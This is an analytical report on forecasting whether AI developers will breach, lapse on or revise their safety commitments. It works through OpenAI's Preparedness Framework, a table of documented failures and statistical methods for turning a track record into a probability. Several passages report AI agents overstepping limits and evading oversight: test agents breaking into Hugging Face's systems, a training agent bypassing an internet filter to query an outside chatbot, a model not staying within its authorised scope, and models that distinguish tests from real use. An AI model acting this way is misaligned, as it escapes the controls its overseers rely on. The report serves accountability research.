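# Estimating the probability that AI developers fail their own safety commitments

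## What developers promise and what counts as failing

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. These capabilities include helping an amateur make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, and automating AI research itself. Most of these promises are voluntary, although a few governments have begun to give them legal force, and companies mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept them. Governments, customers and the public therefore have reason to ask how likely a developer is to fail its own commitments within the next year, for example. Few published forecasts address that question directly, and there is no settled method for answering it, but any method has to start from what the companies promised.

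### The promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to a list of voluntary commitments with the White House. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts; to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft; to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do; and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Most of these commitments apply regardless of a model's capabilities, so outsiders can check them at any time, and researchers have since scored the companies on them.

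Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, setting thresholds at which severe risks, unless mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Each company would also explain how it meant to keep risk below those thresholds and, in the extreme case, would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not. The signatories could choose their own thresholds and define them by a model's capabilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use. Most chose capabilities, which Koessler and colleagues consider a less principled measure than risk but much easier to evaluate.

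In the Seoul text, companies largely promise to make further commitments, which they set out in detail in their own frameworks. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, before Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, found that twelve frameworks had been published by December 2025. By then, four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to twenty, so on METR's count at least eight signatories had not published one.

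The core of most frameworks is an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a threshold, the developer will either put stated safeguards in place before going further or stop. A developer cannot break this commitment until one of its models reaches the threshold, so a clean record from years when no model came close is weak evidence about what the developer will do when one does. Some frameworks also leave out commitments that others include, and a developer cannot break a commitment it never made. METR found safeguards for deployment in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

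### One threshold, from test to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, and it may not release the model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

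Before releasing a model, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests, using the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have crossed a capability threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask experts for a deeper study. If the model has crossed it, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways the harm could occur and how well the protections work against each. The group then recommends release, further evaluation or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

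In 2026 a model met the Critical condition for the first time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company now monitored every use of Astra that involved tools, required its strictest security controls for all work on the model, and had left a significant number of workloads paused until they met those controls. It had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because agents running an OpenAI cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

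The formal finding came on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data might have included the material, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient.

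OpenAI released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the Critical rating. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations received it first, subscribers and developers were to follow within days, and OpenAI kept the strongest cyber features for a small group of trusted testers. The company was still applying the framework in November, when it gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and restricted it to vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports. It had also added its own safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it goes to the public, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

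The if-then rule appears to have worked, since a test led to a finding, which led to a delay and new protections. But it is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed the rule exactly. The rule was to halt development until Critical-level safeguards had been specified, and during August the company continued some smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. A strict reader could call that a breach if "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger the rule and "halt" means all development. A lenient reader could answer that the rule applied only from the formal finding of 1 September, by which time OpenAI had described its safeguards. OpenAI also wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. It was still promising an update in mid-August, but its September finding used the 2025 wording of the threshold and mentioned no new edition. Whether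 that is a missed commitment or only a wrong forecast depends on how strictly one reads the word "expect".

The vaguest term, "sufficiently minimize", governs release, and OpenAI decides what it means. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### Four ways to fall short

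This report uses "failure" as an umbrella term. We use an invented developer, Larkfield, to distinguish the kinds of failure it covers. Larkfield's framework has one threshold, which is whether a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. If a model can, Larkfield will not release it until a filter blocks such requests and outside testers have tried and failed to get past the filter. Larkfield also promises to publish its test results within 30 days of any release.

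A developer breaches a commitment when it acts against that commitment while it is in force. In March, Larkfield's tests show that a new model is over the threshold. A rival launches in April, and Larkfield releases its own model the same week with a filter that no outsider has tried to bypass.

A lapse is a missed deadline, report or procedural step. It would be a lapse if Larkfield builds the filter, the outside testers fail to get past it, and the release goes ahead properly, but the test results appear late, on day 75. The delay makes nobody less safe in this case. But lapses can be more serious than they look, because a late or skipped test might have exposed a breach.

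In a revision, the developer changes or drops the commitment before it applies. In February, before any model has tested above the threshold, Larkfield edits its framework so that outside testing happens "where feasible". In April it releases the model with an untested filter. The public gets the same product as in the breach case, but Larkfield never broke a rule that was in force at the time. People disagree about whether a revision counts as a failure, and the estimates depend heavily on the answer.

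An unrecognised crossing happens when a model passes a threshold and the developer does not notice. Larkfield's tests put the model safely below the threshold, so Larkfield releases it without a filter. In August a university team gives the same model better tools and shows that it was above the threshold all along. Everyone at Larkfield followed the rule, but the tests missed the crossing, so the requirement to add a filter was never triggered.

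Developers have revised their commitments in practice, and a model could also cross a threshold without anyone noticing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework named cyberattack capability as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided. Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped the category, although Anthropic still runs the tests. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques keep appearing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

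A developer can weaken its safeguards without breaking its commitment if the commitment includes a clause allowing this and the developer meets the clause's conditions. Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

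### From a worry to a forecastable question

"Will OpenAI fail?" is too vague to assign a probability to. As the halt rule shows, two careful people could agree on every fact about Astra and still answer differently. A usable question specifies one promise, the version of the document in force, a horizon (the period the probability covers), a judge, and resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event has happened.

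A forecast about a developer's promise needs to name the document that contains it. OpenAI has had two such documents since May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The forecast also needs to name the version, because thresholds change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, so a forecast made in the spring could resolve differently under the old and new texts. Finally, the forecast needs a judge because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, developers often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for a third party to verify that a model has crossed a threshold.

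Some promises are specific enough for a forecaster to use almost unchanged. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal, listed in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards by 1 January 2027. The method had to match the combined findings of the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for such discoveries). Anthropic said in advance that a report comparing the two sets of findings would determine whether it had met the goal, and it declared the goal complete on 6 October. However, Anthropic itself set the goal, wrote the comparison and announced the result, which weakens the test.

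Others need rebuilding. In an essay of 30 November 2026, which Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises, OpenAI stated that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control over the future. There is no agreed test for superintelligence or for having given up control, and no date by which anyone could say that the promise had held. The same essay does contain a more tractable idea, that developers should show sufficient safeguards before they go past a capability threshold, and the Preparedness Framework already has a rule of that kind. An illustrative question built on it might run:

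> In 2027, will OpenAI give the public or paying customers access to a model it has rated Critical while that model's safeguards are unpublished or not in operation?

The resolution criteria, equally illustrative, would then have to close the gaps:

- "Rated Critical" refers to the Preparedness Framework as it stood on 1 December 2026, and later edits do not change the question.
- Trial access for customers counts. Access for hired testers or government evaluators does not.
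- Safeguards are "unpublished" if OpenAI has released no description of them by the day of access. They are "not in operation" if OpenAI, a court or a regulator states as much by 31 March 2028.
- If OpenAI releases no model with a Critical rating in 2027, the answer is no.
- Three named people with no financial tie to any AI developer settle doubtful cases by majority.

This question can be resolved, but it misses some failures. It resolves as "no" if the published safeguards are running but weak, or if a model crosses the threshold unrecognised, since OpenAI would never have given the rating. The panel could rule on whether the safeguards were good enough, but then the probability would partly be a forecast of the panel's standards. It is probably better to write several narrow questions, one for each kind of failure, than a single broad one that nobody can resolve.

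### The probability that later sections use

The event in the 2027 question can happen only if OpenAI releases a Critical model, so its probability depends on the chance of that release. A conditional probability, written P(B | A), is the chance of B given A. Multiplying it by the chance of A gives the chance that both happen: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 50% chance of having a model cross a threshold within twelve months, and a 10% chance of releasing without the required safeguards if that happens. The chance of a breach is then 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. Two people who quote 10% and 5% may therefore hold the same view, with one giving the conditional probability and the other the overall chance of a breach. The rule extends to longer chains of events, provided that each probability assumes all the earlier steps. Anterola and colleagues use it this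 way to model the stages of a cyberattack.

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a group of comparable cases. If 3 of 20 comparable promises failed, the base rate is 15%. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding which promises are comparable.

Developers have been making promises for different lengths of time, so it helps to count breaches per developer-year, meaning one developer observed for one year. Other industries use similar units. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight-hours, and a British rule that a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. To use invented numbers, twelve developers observed for two years give 24 developer-years, and three breaches among them give a rate of 0.125 per developer-year. If breaches occur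 independently at a steady rate, the chance that a given developer commits at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.125), just under 12%. This is slightly below the rate because a few developers would commit more than one.

The chance of at least one failure grows with the number of years. A developer with a 10% chance of failure each year has a 0.9^5, or about 59%, chance of getting through five years without one, which leaves a 41% chance of at least one failure. The same formula works across companies. If twelve developers each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails that year is about 72%.

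Both results assume that failures are independent, which is doubtful. Some developers are probably more likely to fail than others. If half of them never fail and the other half have a 20% chance of failing each year, the average is still 10% a year, but the chance that a randomly chosen developer fails within five years drops to about 34%, because the failures are concentrated in the same companies. Developers also react to each other. OpenAI's clause about rivals, for example, shows how one company's weaker safeguards can lead to another's. If failures tend to happen together in this way, the chance of at least one in a given year is lower than 72%, and the chance of several at once is higher than it would be under independence.

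There are four views of where the inputs to this arithmetic should come from. The first uses past conduct, counting how often developers have kept or broken comparable promises and assuming that rate will continue. The second uses incentives, asking what a developer stands to gain or lose by keeping its word, given what its rivals are likely to do. The third splits a failure into the chain of events that leads to it and estimates the probability of each step given the ones before. The fourth uses informed judgement, combining probabilities from people who know the companies or have a good forecasting record.

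## Estimating from past conduct

Forecasting from past conduct comes from fields such as insurance, where a company sets a driver's premium based partly on her past claims, without working out why she crashed.

The main advantage of estimating from past conduct is that a forecaster only needs to know what the developer did. The outcome already reflects the combined effect of factors that a forecaster reasoning from incentives would have to estimate separately. If a developer releases a model before its safety report is ready, these factors presumably include commercial pressure, the number of staff free to write the report, how much executives thought the promise mattered, and how they expected critics to react.

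A developer's record also shows how it interprets its own wording. Nobody can say in advance which safeguards OpenAI will decide "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but each release decision gives outsiders an example.

There are signs that a developer's conduct persists from one commitment to the next. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and it finished the document six months late. A week later it released a model that appeared to break one of the new rules. Gallagher recounts this history in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to developers' safety policies and violations of them. Someone who expected xAI to treat its second commitment as lightly as its first would have made a good forecast.

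This approach works only if the earlier promises resemble the next one, the developer has not changed much since, and outsiders can tell which promises it kept. The largest study of the subject shows that the last condition is the hardest to meet.

### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. One indicator is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and another is whether it reports the safety evaluations it has carried out. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each of the 480 scores. They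 agreed on 76% of the scores at first and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The study counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest (13%). The first seven companies to sign, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, had the six highest scores.

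Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 23%. Palantir's score, which is zero in the text and full marks in the tables, would account for the difference. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

A zero on the other 47% of promises means that the researchers found no adequate public proof that the company kept the promise, not that the company broke it. For most of these promises, the companies never agreed to publish any proof. A company might have an excellent programme for catching insiders and score zero because it has never described the programme, perhaps for good security reasons. If, hypothetically, companies had kept 60% of the promises on which they scored zero, they would have failed about 19% of all their promises. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share they kept,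 so the study can't supply a base rate of failure.

Public reporting is the only commitment where a score of zero comes close to indicating a failure, because publishing is what the companies promised to do. The average score was 64%, and only five of the 16 companies had published adequate reports of their safety evaluations. Even here, a zero may not be a failure, because the commitments cover only models more powerful than earlier ones, and some signatories may not have released one.

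A score of one can also be misleading. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies had no models that generate audio or images and mostly got the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

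Scorers who consider quality can be harsher. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch judged that most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Microsoft's scheme to reward people for reporting flaws excluded jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft full marks for the same commitment. Microsoft may have widened the scheme in the months between the two assessments, but the commitment is also vague enough to support both judgements.

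Forecasters can use the study mostly to compare developers. Early signatories and Forum members either kept more of their promises or documented them better, and the scores can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

### Grading the text instead

Other studies grade what companies have written in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside the company checks the work. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

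These numbers aren't comparable with the 53% from the White House study, since they measure how much a company has promised, judged by the standards of older industries. They don't measure whether the company keeps those promises, so a company could score 90% and still ignore its framework.

The text of the commitments helps predict where disputes will arise. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues conclude that this vagueness makes it hard to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its commitments.

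A framework whose text scores highly could easily be breached more often than one with a low score, because stricter commitments give a developer more ways to fail. Suppose one developer promises to halt development at a threshold and another promises to consider halting. If both reach the threshold and carry on, only the first has committed a breach. The stricter framework is still better for the public if the developer follows it.

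### The documented failures

The cleanest test so far is the promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025, since the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set the same deadline for all 16 signatories. The failure rate for this promise depends on the resolution criteria. METR's list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included ten of the 16 companies in early 2025, which means six failed (38%). xAI's was a draft full of placeholders, and if it doesn't count, seven failed (44%). The Midas Project (2025) asked whether each company had met every part of the promise and found that the majority had not, including Meta, which had published a framework.

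Most other known cases have no such total to divide by. Journalists and watchdogs uncovered nearly all of them. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, investigated a pledge of computing power for safety research, and BNN Bloomberg (2024) covered OpenAI's later answer to senators. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, covered the late and missing model reports. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported the missed deadline, and xAI's finished framework (2025) gives the date of its last update. The Anthropic entry comes from the company's own October 2024 announcement of a revised framework.

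| Developer | Promise | Date | Kind of failure | Developer's reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, over four years, to controlling superintelligence | July 2023 to May 2024 | Alleged breach: the team responsible received far less | Told senators that it still upheld the promise | Kahn; BNN Bloomberg |
| Anthropic | Run evaluations on the schedule in its framework | Reported October 2024 | Lapse: one set finished three days late | Reported the lapse itself and judged the risk minimal | Anthropic |
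| OpenAI | Publish safety reports for major new models | Early 2025 | Lapse: Deep Research report weeks late | None known | Nolan and Kahn |
| Google | Publish safety reports for major new models | March 2025 | Lapse: Gemini 2.5 Pro report three weeks late | Said it was fulfilling its public commitments | Nolan |
| OpenAI | Publish safety reports for major new models | April 2025 | Disputed lapse: no report for GPT-4.1 | Said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" | Nolan |
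| xAI | Publish a final framework by 10 May 2025 | May 2025 | Lapse: framework dated 20 August | None known | Çelebi; xAI |
| xAI | Not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty | August 2025 | Alleged breach: Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9% | Said the limit didn't apply to a coding model | Gallagher |
| OpenAI | Apply safeguards against misaligned behaviour to a model rated High in cybersecurity | February 2026 | Alleged breach: measures for GPT-5.3-Codex fell short | Called the wording ambiguous | Gallagher |
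| Google | Evaluate any update that brings a material gain in performance | February 2026 | Alleged lapse: no new published evaluation for Gemini 3 Deep Think | Said earlier evaluations applied, then that it had run more | Gallagher |

The lapses are mostly late documents, and nearly all of the more serious entries are disputed. The developer usually argues that the promise meant something narrower or did not cover the model in question, and rarely denies what happened.

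OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 is fair, because the White House commitment covers major releases more powerful than the state of the art, and OpenAI's own reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Google could not have used that defence for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it advertised as the leader on common benchmarks. Google first said that the report was "forthcoming" and later told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was inaccurate. The report was six pages long when it appeared, and a fuller one followed in late June. Sixty British lawmakers later signed an open letter accusing Google of violating its Seoul commitments. They asked the company, which had called the March release a preview, to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model.

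The pledge of computing power shows the problem with a promise that has no clear measure. Six people familiar with the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up to do the work, told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that leadership repeatedly rejected its requests for more chips. A later New Yorker investigation, as summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at around 1% to 2%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. But one of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant an equal amount each year, or very little for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. OpenAI's answer to the senators also described the promise as covering safety research in general, not only the team's work. The four years end in July 2027, so on the most generous reading OpenAI cannot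 yet have broken its promise. On any ordinary reading, disbanding the team meant to do the work is strong evidence that OpenAI did not treat the pledge as binding.

OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex is weaker. This was the first model it had rated High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI acknowledged in the safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It explained that the extra safeguards were meant only for models that can also act on their own over long periods, an ability it said it has no robust way to test for. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the framework's wording wasn't ambiguous.

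In the Deep Think case, the facts themselves are uncertain. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, yet Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations covered it. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, users had access for a week to a model whose evaluation Google hadn't published. Google says it did further testing before the launch. If it did, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model but failed to show that it had.

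The table leaves out revisions, such as Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause.

### Promises kept at a cost

A kept promise is better evidence of future conduct when the developer had to sacrifice more to keep it. Publishing a framework takes some staff time, and a company that keeps only its convenient promises would do it too. Stopping a training run is better evidence because it gives rivals time to catch up.

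OpenAI stopped or delayed several runs in 2026. It first did so in August, when it paused work on Astra that did not yet meet the strictest controls. The halt rule in its Preparedness Framework arguably required that pause.

It's less clear that any written commitment required the two-week stop in training, which covered other models besides Astra and was partly a response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. That run would fall under the halt rule only if it counted as further development of a Critical model.

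A broader pause followed in September. Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got past an internet filter during training on 20 September and sent queries to an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026). In both accounts an agent's behaviour triggered the pause, whereas the framework's halt rule depends on capability, so OpenAI seems to have done more than the framework plainly required. A strict reader could reply that the framework requires Critical-level security controls for a Critical model, and that an agent had just got past one of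 OpenAI's controls.

On 28 September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If OpenAI rated the model Critical, like its predecessor, the framework's rule on release applied. But OpenAI judges its own safeguards, so it could have released the model and claimed to be in compliance, and the framework's wording would probably have let it defend the release. Its decision to shelve the model is therefore the best evidence in the record that the company will make a real sacrifice for safety.

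These decisions should lower a forecaster's estimate of the chance that OpenAI will knowingly release a dangerous model without safeguards, but I would not lower it by much. The pauses came after OpenAI's agents had got out of their test environments, and by September the company was answering questions from the Senate. The pauses are evidence of how OpenAI behaves after a visible incident, and it may behave differently when a test result is awkward and nobody outside the company knows about it.

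### What the list selects for

Outsiders can see on release day that a safety report is missing, but they cannot see whether a company limits access to its model weights. Most of the table therefore concerns reports, deadlines and published test scores. It contains no case about the security of weights, the commitment for which Wang and colleagues found the least evidence. Readers can infer very little from that absence about how well companies protect their weights.

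A list like this also makes companies look better than they deserve to if they make vague promises and never check whether they kept them. Gallagher could accuse xAI of a breach because xAI had written down a number. Anthropic is on the list for a three-day delay because it reviewed its own compliance and published what it found.

The table also reflects which companies get attention. All nine entries concern four American companies that journalists, watchdogs and rivals follow closely. When xAI released Grok 4 in 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted a safety researcher at Anthropic, a direct competitor, who called xAI's lack of safety reporting "reckless". He may well have been right, but smaller developers seldom get such scrutiny. Kept promises get even less, since a report published on time isn't news. The table therefore has no denominator, and dividing its nine entries by the number of developers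 or years would not give a failure rate.

Some failures never reach the public. A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites an OpenAI employee quoted in Time as saying that incidents related to those of the summer had "been happening for a while" inside the company. The remark is secondhand and comes from one unnamed person, and an incident isn't necessarily a broken commitment. But the remark is a reason to treat the public list of failures as a minimum.

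The list has the fewest cases for the promises that matter most, which are promises to halt or withhold a model. These are seldom tested, while reporting promises are tested often because developers release models every few weeks. For the question of whether OpenAI will release a Critical model without working safeguards in 2027, the closest precedents are its restricted releases of Astra and GPT-6 Cyber in 2026, and OpenAI judged its own safeguards in both cases.

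## Turning a track record into a probability

Reliability engineers often have to estimate how likely a part is to fail when it has failed only a few times, or never. Their method for nuclear plants needs only the number of failures and the length of time observed. A forecaster can use the same method to estimate how likely AI developers are to break their safety commitments.

### From a count to a forecast

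Suppose outsiders have watched six developers for two years each and recorded three failures of the same kind. These numbers are illustrative, because the real list of failures doesn't come with a total observation time. Three failures in 12 developer-years is a rate of 0.25 per developer-year, which implies a 22% chance that a given developer fails at least once in the next year. But this calculation assumes the rate is exactly 0.25, and a true rate of 0.1 or 0.5 could also plausibly produce three failures in that time.

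A better method assumes that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate. Let k be the number of failures recorded, T the developer-years observed, and h the developer-years that the forecast covers. If the rate were known to be r, the chance of no failure during h would be e^(−rh). Since it isn't known, the forecaster takes a weighted average of this chance over all possible values of r.

The weight on each rate is the product of two quantities. One is how well the rate explains the record, which is proportional to r^k × e^(−rT). The other is the prior, meaning how plausible the forecaster found that rate before seeing the record. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which is proportional to 1/√r. The chance of no failure then averages out at (T/(T+h))^(k+0.5), so the chance of at least one is:

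> 1 − (T/(T+h))^(k+0.5)

To see roughly why, we can treat the past and future as one period of length T + h, with failures scattered over it at random. Each failure falls in the past with probability T/(T+h). The future is free of failures only if they all fall in the past, and the probability of that is T/(T+h) raised to the power of the number of failures.

The extra 0.5 comes from the prior, which adds the equivalent of half a failure to the record. Jeffreys designed the prior to give the same answer whether the forecaster works in failures per year or in years between failures. It is called weak because even a few real failures outweigh it.

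With k = 3 and T = 12, the chance that one developer fails in the next year is 1 − (12/13)^3.5, or about 24%. For five developers over one year, h is 5, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (12/17)^3.5, or about 70%. Treating the five as independent, each with a 24% chance, would give 75%. The formula gives a lower chance because all five share the same unknown rate, so if that rate is low, it is low for all of them.

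The 24% is an average over a wide range. Given this record and prior, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between 0.09 and 0.59 per developer-year, which corresponds to a one-year probability between 9% and 44%. The choice of prior matters less here. A flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible, replaces the 0.5 with 1 and raises the estimate to 27%. But with no failures on record, the same switch would double the estimate from 4% to 8%.

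Some forecasters use an older shortcut, Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of events and two to the number of trials, then divides the first by the second. For events spread over time, the result depends on how long a trial is assumed to last. After one year without a failure, the rule gives a 33% chance of a failure in the next year if the year counts as one trial, but 48% if it counts as twelve monthly trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) explain this problem and propose a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. The rate formula avoids the problem because it doesn't divide time into trials.

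### When the rate isn't constant

Developers differ, so a single rate probably doesn't fit them all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* infers from the uneven record on earlier voluntary commitments that adherence probably varies by company and by subject. Suppose one developer committed all three failures in the example. The pooled estimate still gives every developer a 24% chance of failure, which seems too high for the other five. An estimate based only on the offender's own two years gives it a 76% chance, but relies heavily on a short record.

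A hierarchical model is a compromise that assumes each developer has its own failure rate, drawn from an industry-wide distribution. If that distribution has an average of 0.25 and counts for as much as four developer-years of evidence (again, illustrative numbers), the offender has a 46% chance of failing next year and each of the other developers has a 14% chance.

Failures may also come in clusters. OpenAI and Google were both late with safety reports in early 2025, possibly because they were racing each other. Suppose the six developers in the example were observed over the same two years, and all three failures came from a single episode in which half of them failed. The record is then one episode in two years, and the chance that at least one of five developers fails next year drops from 70% to about 45%. The forecast for a single developer hardly changes, at 28% instead of 24%, so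 clustering matters mainly for questions about the whole industry.

The rate could change as models approach higher thresholds, because more commitments will apply at once and they will be harder to keep. Part of the record also concerns promises that no longer exist, because some frameworks became weaker or less specific in revisions that Stelling and colleagues document. A forecaster who expects next year's rate to be double the past rate can double h, which raises the probability from 24% to 42%. If she only thinks that old evidence has become less relevant, she can count each past failure and each past year at half weight. That gives 27% and widens the 90% range to between 6% and 55%, but it doesn't show whether the rate is rising or falling.

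The biggest problem is that the failures on record are mostly late or missing documents. These are weak evidence of whether a developer would halt a model, which is a much bigger sacrifice than publishing a report, and even a developer that always publishes on time might refuse. A forecaster should therefore count breaches of halting rules separately, and calculate their rate using only the periods when a rule required a developer to halt.

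Getting that time wrong can change the estimate greatly. Twelve developer-years without a breach of a halting rule would give a 4% chance of a breach in the next year. But if a model was over the threshold for only one of those years, T is 1 and the chance is 29%. The 29% comes almost entirely from the prior, since a flat prior would give 50%. The AI record alone can't support a forecast about halting, so a forecaster needs other evidence.

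### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

Other industries have made voluntary promises whose deadlines have already passed. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions ended in 2020, using data from CDP, which collects companies' own climate disclosures. It included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's emissions, either from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

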